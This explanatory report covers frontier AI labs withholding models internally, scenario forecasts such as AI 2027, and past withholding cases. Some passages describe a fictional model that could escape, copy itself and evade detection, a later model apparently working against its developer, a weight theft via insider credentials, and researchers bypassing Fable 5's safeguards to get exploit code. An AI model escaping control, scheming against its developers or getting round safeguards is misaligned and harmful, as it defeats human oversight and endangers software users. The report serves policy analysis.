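# Keeping frontier AI models in-house to lengthen the lead over open-weight models

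## What is internal-only deployment, and why might it lengthen a lead?

Internal-only deployment means using an AI model only inside the company that built it. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models and sell access to them. Some researchers and commentators expect these frontier labs to start keeping their strongest models to themselves and using them to build the next ones. Other developers, including those who release their models for anyone to download, might then fall further behind.

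### From open weights to internal use

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, alter it and train it further. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. The developer of a closed model keeps it on servers that the developer or its partners control. Customers send requests to those servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive only the model's output. The developer of a closed model can also refuse a customer or switch the model off, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once people have copies.

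Internal deployment is any use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. Internal-only deployment is the case where they cannot. It differs from a limited release, in which a lab gives access only to chosen partners or vetted users. A model may stay internal-only for a few weeks or permanently, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for models that stay inside a company for their entire lifetime. Safe Superintelligence has more or less announced such a plan. It intends to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) infer in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that everything it builds on the way will very likely stay in-house.

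Even a model sold to the public can be a stronger tool inside the lab than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Labs can also give an internal model things that customers' copies don't get, such as the company's private code and the ability to launch training runs.

### The internal–public gap and the open-weight lag

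Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and its staff start using it at once. In April the lab puts it on sale. In October another developer publishes an open-weight model that is just as capable.

The internal–public gap is how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of the best model it offers the public, which here is three months. The open-weight lag is how long after a closed model's release an open-weight model of equal capability appears. Counted from the sale in April, it is six months. The lab's staff had the capability nine months before the open-weight developer did, which is the sum of the gap and the lag. Outsiders can normally test only what is on sale, so they would measure the lead as six months rather than nine.

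The three-month figure is invented but realistic. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

If the lab instead holds the model back for a year and sells it the following January, the effect on the open-weight developer depends on how it was going to catch up. If it needs to learn from the released model, its six months start only with the sale. If it is catching up through its own research, the sale date makes no difference.

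| When the open-weight model appears | Lab sells in April | Lab sells the next January |
|---|---|---|
| Follower needs the released model | October, 9 months after the lab's staff had it | July of the next year, 18 months after |
| Follower gets there by its own research | October, 9 months after | October, 9 months after |

Real followers fall somewhere between the two rows, and much of the dispute over withholding is about where they fall. In the bottom right cell, the open-weight model comes out three months before the closed one goes on sale. Measuring the lag from the sale date misleadingly gives minus three months, even though the lab's real lead has not changed.

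As of December 2026, the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff at both companies who worry about releasing these models. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed models on sale.

### When the best model is also a researcher

AI research is a loop in which people choose an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment on expensive chips, read the result and choose again. AI speeds up research by taking over parts of this loop, and it has already taken over a good deal at the frontier labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, speeding up code that trains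 a small AI model without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

That exercise has a fixed goal and a clear score, which is the kind of work models do best. Anthropic believes people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. OpenAI has found its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) just as uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models).

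The progress multiplier is how many times faster a lab's AI research advances with AI help than without it. It is easy to overestimate from individual researchers' experience. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Research as a whole also speeds up less than coding does, because researchers still have to wait for the chips to finish running their experiments.

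An outside estimate of the lab's overall speed is lower. The evaluation group METR had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If so, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra AI help, which means that help multiplied its speed by roughly 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). This calculation is rough because it leaves out whatever help AI was already giving in the earlier period, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

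A multiplier of that size makes a strong model more valuable to its owner. Researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive labour, and a model that can do their work can run in as many copies as the lab has chips for. Stix and colleagues imagine a lab going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, at which point income from selling access "may quickly pale" beside what the lab earns by using the model internally. No lab is near that yet. But Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the company's new model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months because of Astra. He was praising his own company's product, so his claim deserves some discount,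 but the advantage he describes ended with general release.

Faster progress also widens the gap in capability between a lab's internal and public models, even if the delay between them stays the same, as the podcaster Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. By METR's central estimate, a three-month gap now contains as much progress as six months used to, with a range of about four to nine months. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the pace has changed sharply since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI.

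### The argument in steps

The case that withholding lengthens a lead goes like this:

1. Followers learn from released models. They can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which the signatories of an open letter that Willison (2026) quotes describe as widely used. They can also use the stronger model as a tool in their own research.
2. Followers learn less from a model they cannot use. They can collect no outputs from it and put it to no work. They are left with whatever the lab publishes and whatever leaks out.
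3. The lab meanwhile improves faster, because the withheld model is doing research for it.

Withholding a model can therefore lengthen the lead both by slowing followers and by speeding up the lab. But it speeds up the lab only if release is a burden, because a lab that sells its best model also uses it in-house and gets the same help from it in step 3. Patel thinks release is a burden. Before a lab can sell a model, it has to build filters against misuse and interfaces for customers, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model further on things like slide design that its own researchers don't need. All of that takes effort away from research. If the burden is small, the argument depends almost entirely on what followers lose in steps 1 and 2.

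Three questions follow. The first is about follower lag, and asks how much of the followers' speed depends on released models. The answer determines which of the table's two rows applies. The second is about outside visibility, or what rivals, governments and the public could still find out about a model they cannot use. Rivals benefit just from knowing that a capability is possible, and governments have their own reasons for wanting information about the model. The third is about commercial incentives. Frontier models are expensive to train, and a lab that stops selling its best one gives up income while its competitors keep selling theirs.

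Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also said that pressure to make money, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting about capabilities work against secrecy. The sample is small, and the participants were guessing what a handful of executives would decide.

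### Safety, secrecy and scarce chips

Labs may withhold a model for quite different reasons, and from outside the result looks the same.

Labs most readily cite safety as their reason for keeping a model in-house. A model that can find software flaws or help design a pathogen may do harm in the wrong hands, and a lab may want time to test it and build safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that controlling AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, so chief executives are not alone in this worry. A lab motivated by safety has good reason to choose limited release over none. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) suggests giving security firms access during the delay so they can repair weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model.

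Labs may also keep models in-house to avoid helping competitors. The same AI Frontiers article asks, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" Stix and colleagues add that if the first lab to reach human-level AI stands to take most of the market, each lab has a reason to deny its rivals both the model and any news of it. Anthropic has cited a similar motive for withholding information. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that guards descriptions of its progress for this reason could well come to guard its models too, though Anthropic does sell very capable ones.

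Limited computing power is another reason to keep a model in-house, because chips used to serve customers aren't available for experiments. The largest models are also the most expensive to serve. One of the interviewed researchers expected labs to train a big model and never release it, partly because serving it would be uneconomical and partly because rivals might distill it. The labs would instead distill it themselves into cheaper models and sell those. This is one person's forecast, not a report of what a lab has done.

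A lab's motive for withholding a model affects followers mainly through how long the lab withholds it and what it releases in the meantime. A lab worried about misuse can release the model once its safeguards work. A lab short of chips can release it when it has more, and until then followers can still learn from the smaller model it sells. A lab that wants to stay ahead has no similar point at which to release, and its reason to withhold the model gets stronger as the model gets better at research.

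## What do scenario forecasts say leading labs will do?

Several groups have tried to predict, month by month, what leading labs will do with their best models. The most detailed attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They intended the story as a prediction and wrote that it was "not a recommendation". They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, although their median dates were later.

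Writing a story like this means spelling out who does what and why, so readers can check whether each decision makes sense. The story doesn't give odds, though, and even if every step is the writers' best guess, a long chain of guesses will probably go wrong somewhere. Kokotajlo and colleagues also trusted the part up to the end of 2026 more than the rest, because there they were mostly extending existing trends. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

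### What OpenBrain releases and what it keeps

In late 2025 OpenBrain sells a model called Agent-0, while its staff work with a successor, Agent-1, that is especially good at AI research. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after several rival models, one of them open-weight, have matched or beaten Agent-0. Late that year, as rivals start to catch up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper.

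In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger and keeps the model in-house. *AI 2027* puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, and adds that the company in fact wants to focus on its own AI research. A footnote gives two more reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and labs often take a few months to release a model after getting internal results. To outsiders, the decision to withhold Agent-2 would therefore look at first like an ordinary delay.

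According to another footnote, safety researchers had worried about models that automate AI research mainly because labs would use them internally and leave everyone else unable to keep up. OpenBrain instead cites the ability to automate AI research as a reason not to inform the public.

Agent-3 follows in March 2027. OpenBrain intends to keep it in-house for the foreseeable future, so the safety team puts less effort into defences against misuse by customers. Patel expects this to be one benefit of not releasing a model. In July, trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything people can) and releasing Agent-3-mini, a distilled version of Agent-3 that is less capable but ten times cheaper. OpenBrain designed it so that serving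 customers would not hold up its internal work.

| Date in the story | Best model in-house | Best model on sale | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 times |
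| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 times |

The last column covers only better training methods. In the scenario, these account for about half of normal AI progress, and the other half comes from more computing power, which AI does not speed up. A tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

OpenBrain makes all three releases when rivals are catching up with what it sells. Under that pressure, it gives customers its best model in 2026 but only a weaker copy of its best model in 2027, after they have waited about six months for anything at Agent-2's level.

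### How the Chinese follower stays close

OpenBrain's most dangerous rival is DeepCent, an invented Chinese company. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. DeepCent is falling further behind because its weaker models help less with research. Chinese intelligence could try to steal OpenBrain's weights, but its leaders expect to succeed only once because OpenBrain would then tighten security. They debate whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

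In *AI 2027*, China waits until February 2027 to steal a model, then takes Agent-2, a month after OpenBrain decided not to release it. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the file, about three terabytes, in pieces from some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. Because OpenBrain never offered Agent-2 through an API, DeepCent could not have copied it that way, but withholding the model does nothing to stop the theft. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by co-author Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, says that China steals the weights and "maintains near-parity".

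By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has about half its computing power. DeepCent's AI makes its research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. OpenBrain has closed many of the fast connections out of its data centres, and American wiretaps have caught the last spy, so DeepCent must now train its own models. AI 2027 considers the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

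A two-month lead is also equivalent to between ten months and two years of progress at the normal rate, if algorithms account for half of normal progress. Under that assumption, OpenBrain's overall rate of progress rises from about 5 times normal in June to about 12 times normal in August.

The trailing American companies, which have no stolen weights, are about six months behind in July, so the theft gains DeepCent roughly four months, assuming it would otherwise have done no better than they did. Much of the later plot depends on those four months. When OpenBrain's safety team asks to shelve Agent-4, which seems to be working against the company, the leadership hesitates because DeepCent is so close. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that an arms race with a Chinese company is the story's main driving plot, and that plot does depend heavily on one successful theft.

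Open-weight models do not appear in the main story of *AI 2027* after early 2026, so the scenario is only indirect evidence about how far they would lag. A developer that publishes its weights and has no spies inside OpenBrain would at best match the trailing American companies, which are six months or more behind OpenBrain.

### Who knows about the withheld models

In AI 2027, only about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials have full knowledge of Agent-2, along with Chinese spies. The President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3 in May 2027. Most other officials, academics and journalists keep underestimating the pace of progress, partly because few of them can use the newest models.

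America's allies learn less about OpenBrain's models, and for much of the year the British government knows less about them than Chinese intelligence does. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counted only external release as deployment, so the agreement doesn't cover models it keeps in-house. Five Eyes intelligence alliance members get limited API access to Agent-3 in August. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

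### Scenarios in which followers need no theft

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre chose them partly for their variety, so that policymakers could test plans against different futures, and does not say how likely each one is.

The "Take-off" scenario is the closest to *AI 2027*. In Take-off, the leading American company, FrontierAI, keeps its newest model in-house in 2027 because customers are using too many of its chips. It skips time-consuming safety guardrails and counts on private demonstrations to impress investors. AI agents triple the speed of research both at FrontierAI and at UnboundAI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

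In the scenario, American officials worry that China dominates open-weight AI, so late in the year FrontierAI publishes an open-weight model. It trains the model largely with publicly known methods so as to reveal little, and the model is already five months out of date when it is released. Two days later UnboundAI publishes a set of models, the best of which is better than FrontierAI's at software engineering but worse at general reasoning and acting independently. UnboundAI made this progress mainly through its own research, so FrontierAI's secrecy has hardly slowed it. A year later FrontierAI sells its best system through an API, and UnboundAI responds two months after that with three models. This time it publishes only the two smaller ones, which suggests that open-weight developers may also start to withhold models once they are strong enough.

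In an ending called "Decentralised mayhem", FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done, and within four months an American open-weight company has a comparable model. A follower can learn a leader's methods by hiring its researchers whether or not the leader sells its model.

In other scenarios from the Centre, open-weight developers fall behind for commercial and political reasons. In "Big AI", investors press the leading American open-weight company to sell its best models and publish only smaller, older ones, and the US government then restricts the publication of large models. Chinese companies, short of chips, are more than a year behind. In "Diplomacy", the United States and China forbid their companies to release more capable models but allow internal development to continue. Internal-only deployment becomes government policy,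 and outside safety researchers lose access to the systems they are trying to make safe.

One of the five, "Arms race", repeats much of *AI 2027*, including a secret circle of 200 people and Chinese spies who wait for a better model before stealing one. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's advisers, so the agreement between the two scenarios is weak corroboration.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

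In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the next two years. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese labs' use of American chips in foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

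Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It adds that models will need chips too as they take over more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures make a growing lead plausible, but Anthropic doesn't show how it gets from them to the range of 12 to 24 months. It is also arguing for policies that would hurt its Chinese competitors, so the range is best read as an interested company's claim about what its proposals could achieve.

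Anthropic's plan does not require labs to keep their best models in-house. Anthropic wants American companies to sell AI to most of the world while shutting out Chinese labs, and in its favourable scenario for 2028, American labs release major new models. It also disagrees with *AI 2027* about how China keeps up. It says Chinese labs do so by obtaining American chips despite the rules and by gaining access to American models, which they distill and use as research tools. It does not list stolen weights. If Anthropic is right, withholding a model would set Chinese labs back to some extent, whereas in *AI 2027* it barely affects DeepCent.

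A lead over China is also different from a lead over open-weight models. Anyone in China can download an open-weight model, wherever its developer is based, so if China has nothing similar to the best American models for 12 to 24 months, open-weight models must be at least that far behind too. But a long lead over open-weight models doesn't guarantee a long lead over China, because a Chinese lab could have a closed model two months behind while open-weight models were two years behind. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed.

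### How the forecasts had fared by December 2026

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called it "very wrong" to assume one front-runner with competitors three or more months behind. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as close together, and expected researchers who change employers to keep spreading ideas among them. If so, labs would have less room to withhold models. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 in-house for six months because no other American company has anything like it. If rivals were two months behind, by the same reasoning it would release something comparable around March.

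The first results supported the essay. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025. It found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that the top American companies were within two months of each other. A reader commented that customers now seemed to get the best coding agents only about a month after the labs' own staff. The reader had taken the scenario to imply a delay of at least four months. Someone who appears to be one of the forecasters agreed and said they had forgotten to mention this in the post. The omission fits a warning in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades an earlier forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, that concrete numbers are the easiest predictions to score but strategic ones may matter more.

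Labs started holding models back later in 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, nine months before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, and by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than the ones they sold. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that labs would withhold models, but not that they would give selected outside companies access. In the scenario, government officials and spies are the only outsiders with access to a withheld model until allied governments get access in August 2027.

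The story's forecast that the Chinese follower would be six months behind in mid-2026 was close. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading ones. Like any comparison with public models, this estimate leaves out the gap between labs' internal and public models. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that gap had added a few months to OpenAI's lead over an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, which came out a month after OpenAI's comparable o1.

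A gap of three to nine months fits second-tier American companies better than the top ones. In summer 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* described new models from SpaceXAI and Meta as "just months behind the frontier".

*AI 2027* also depicts AI doubling the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by the end of 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic implies a multiplier of roughly 1.7. Both numbers are too rough to tell which is higher, but the scenario no longer looks too fast on this point. The Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario has held up less well, because it depicts AI progress levelling off by late 2026. Anthropic's scenarios are for 2028 and can't be scored yet, though a lead of months is closer to the scenario Anthropic warns against.

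The steps that matter most for withholding are still to come. *AI 2027* puts the decision on Agent-2 in January 2027, the theft in February and a superhuman coder in March. Kokotajlo now expects a slower schedule. His median date for a milestone similar to the superhuman coder is mid-2028, more than a year later than in the scenario, though a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project moved it up from late 2029. The milestone is the point where a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

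## Which models have labs held back, and for how long?

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and Anthropic had its first Claude for most of a year. In the later scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional lab called OpenBrain keeps a model to itself for about six months, and much of the story follows from that decision.

These delays are hard to compare because a model has no single finishing date. A model first learns from a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and months of further training and testing can follow. For some models the only known date is the end of pretraining, and for others it is the day staff started using the model or the day outsiders first heard of it. Counting from the end of pretraining overstates how long the lab chose to wait, since some of the later work was unavoidable, and using the day outsiders first heard of the model understates it.

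### From GPT-2 to o1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't know what would happen when people could generate text on demand.

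Two researchers from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019, before OpenAI released its own model of that size in November. They used roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights, but its paper described the model and how the company had gathered the training text.

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered the model through an API, at first only to approved applicants, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. It said that selling access would pay for research, that few people could run so large a model anyway, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. Meta gave researchers a model of the same size, OPT-175B, in May 2022, about two years after OpenAI described GPT-3.

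Google was more cautious. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but didn't release a version to the general public until March 2023, when it launched Bard in response to ChatGPT. In May 2022 it described Imagen, which generates images from text, but declined to release it because of possible misuse and the biases it had learned from its training images. Three months later, Stability AI and its academic partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a similar model. Unlike Stability AI, Google also had a valuable reputation to protect.

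Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the race to build stronger AI. It began selling Claude in March 2023, when other public models had come closer to it in capability. This is the early case most like the scenarios, though that Claude was far too weak to do research by itself.

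GPT-4 came out the same month. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, that the model's pretraining ended about seven months earlier. Stix and colleagues put the gap at six months. OpenAI spent much of that time making the model safer and more reliable, so only part of the delay was a choice to wait.

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Buck says OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed. OpenAI probably had only an early version then, so the finished o1 must have been held back for less time.

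Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The first version had been on sale for seven months by then and an updated one for three, so the delay could have been two to nine months, depending on which version he meant.

### OpenAI's olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Three weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a different model. AI Frontiers predicted that the olympiad model would stay in-house for months and said such delays were increasingly common.

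OpenAI had used a general-purpose reasoning model, according to Scientific American, so the model it held back was not just a specialist tool for mathematicians. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, later promised a "much better version" in the coming months. The Decoder quotes him as explaining that "public releases nowadays have high requirements for level of polish", which is plausible for an experimental model. Cost may also have mattered, since a model that runs for hours on one problem is expensive to offer to millions of people.

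In November 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. It specialized in mathematics, and the problems had been public for four months, so DeepSeek had not matched everything OpenAI's model could do. On that one skill, though, DeepSeek was only four months behind a model that OpenAI had announced but not released.

OpenAI continued to test internal models on mathematics. *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes running one on ten research-level problems, at least two of which had been open for years before the challenge's creators solved them.

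### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check that an early version wouldn't damage the company's systems before giving staff general access. The model passed, and staff began using it widely on 24 February 2026.

Tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic concluded that general access would help attackers as well as defenders. In April, six weeks after its staff got the model, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small number of partners access so they could find and fix flaws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, did not require it to limit access.

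Outside commentators mostly accepted the reason for holding the model back. Zvi Mowshowitz thought a general release would have let anyone with a credit card break into almost all the world's software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Simon Willison wrote that the risks were credible and that giving defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic may also have held back Mythos Preview because it didn't have the chips to serve it to everybody. Partners pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they send and $125 for every million they receive, according to Anthropic. In June OpenAI priced its new flagship at $5 and $30. The higher price could mean that Mythos Preview is expensive to run, but partners who can't get anything similar elsewhere may just be willing to pay more.

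Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. In late June, *Beware delaying public deployment* said that four months had passed since the model's first internal use. It argued that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe.

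The four-month figure is correct for Mythos Preview itself, but the public got most of its capabilities sooner. On 9 June, 15 weeks after staff got Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it built on a newer and stronger model.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Everyone can use Fable 5 for most purposes, but when smaller AI systems called classifiers detect work on cyberattacks, they send the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

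Another classifier covers requests about building frontier AI, such as setting up pretraining or designing AI chips, and also routes them to an Opus model. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other developers whose models may be as dangerous as its own and less well guarded. The filter denies competitors a research tool that Anthropic's staff can use. Anthropic put the model on sale but withheld the part most useful for catching up, and release dates don't reflect this kind of withholding.

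Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers. Withholding a model usually leaves the lab's own researchers free to use it, but this order barred some of them too.

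Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named models that others could test.

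RANE (2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which the technique gave access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China obtaining the model. If so, the government was protecting an American lead as well as guarding against one bug. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

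Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day some organisations got Mythos 5 back. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It planned a general release within weeks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

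The policy behind the request was an executive order from earlier in June, which told federal agencies to set up a scheme for companies to voluntarily give the government new models up to 30 days before wider release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's delay was also voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to shut down its best products, so OpenAI may have thought it had little choice. GPT-5.6 was still open only to vetted partners on 1 July, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

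OpenAI had probably been testing GPT-5.6 internally for at least six weeks before the preview. WaveSpeed's *GPT-5.6 Just Showed Up in OpenAI's Codex Logs* (2026) reports that by 13 May an outside researcher had spotted a single mention of the model in the logs of OpenAI's coding agent. One log entry reported on a vendor's blog is thin evidence that testing had begun by then, so the date is a guess.

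The two episodes split the administration's allies in the technology industry. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that restricting access to the best American models could make the country lose its lead. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity in two separate security evaluations. If those evaluations were right, the United States had little lead left to protect in cybersecurity, the area that prompted the restrictions.

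### Mathematics from unreleased models

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least a decade. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) describes the 249 pages of manuscripts that came with the announcement. By September Sottiaux was writing about the wait for Astra in the past tense, so OpenAI had probably released it within two months of the announcement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long its staff had used the model before August.

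Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI produced even more striking results in October and November. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used a research version of Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and Alpöge published millions of lines of code that let a computer check it. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems.

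An unreleased Claude had also made progress on the hypothesis for Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee with no training in the subject. Sumner asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem, and it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When he asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound, a partial result that Anthropic published.

These results are better evidence of a gap than a company's description of its own model, because anyone with the right software can check a proof. They don't show how large the gap is in other kinds of work. A lab can also use far more computing power on a famous problem than a customer would pay for, so some of the difference may come from the extra computing power rather than a better model.

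### The debate over never releasing

On 24 November Mills reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new models. Her sources said both companies were struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to release.

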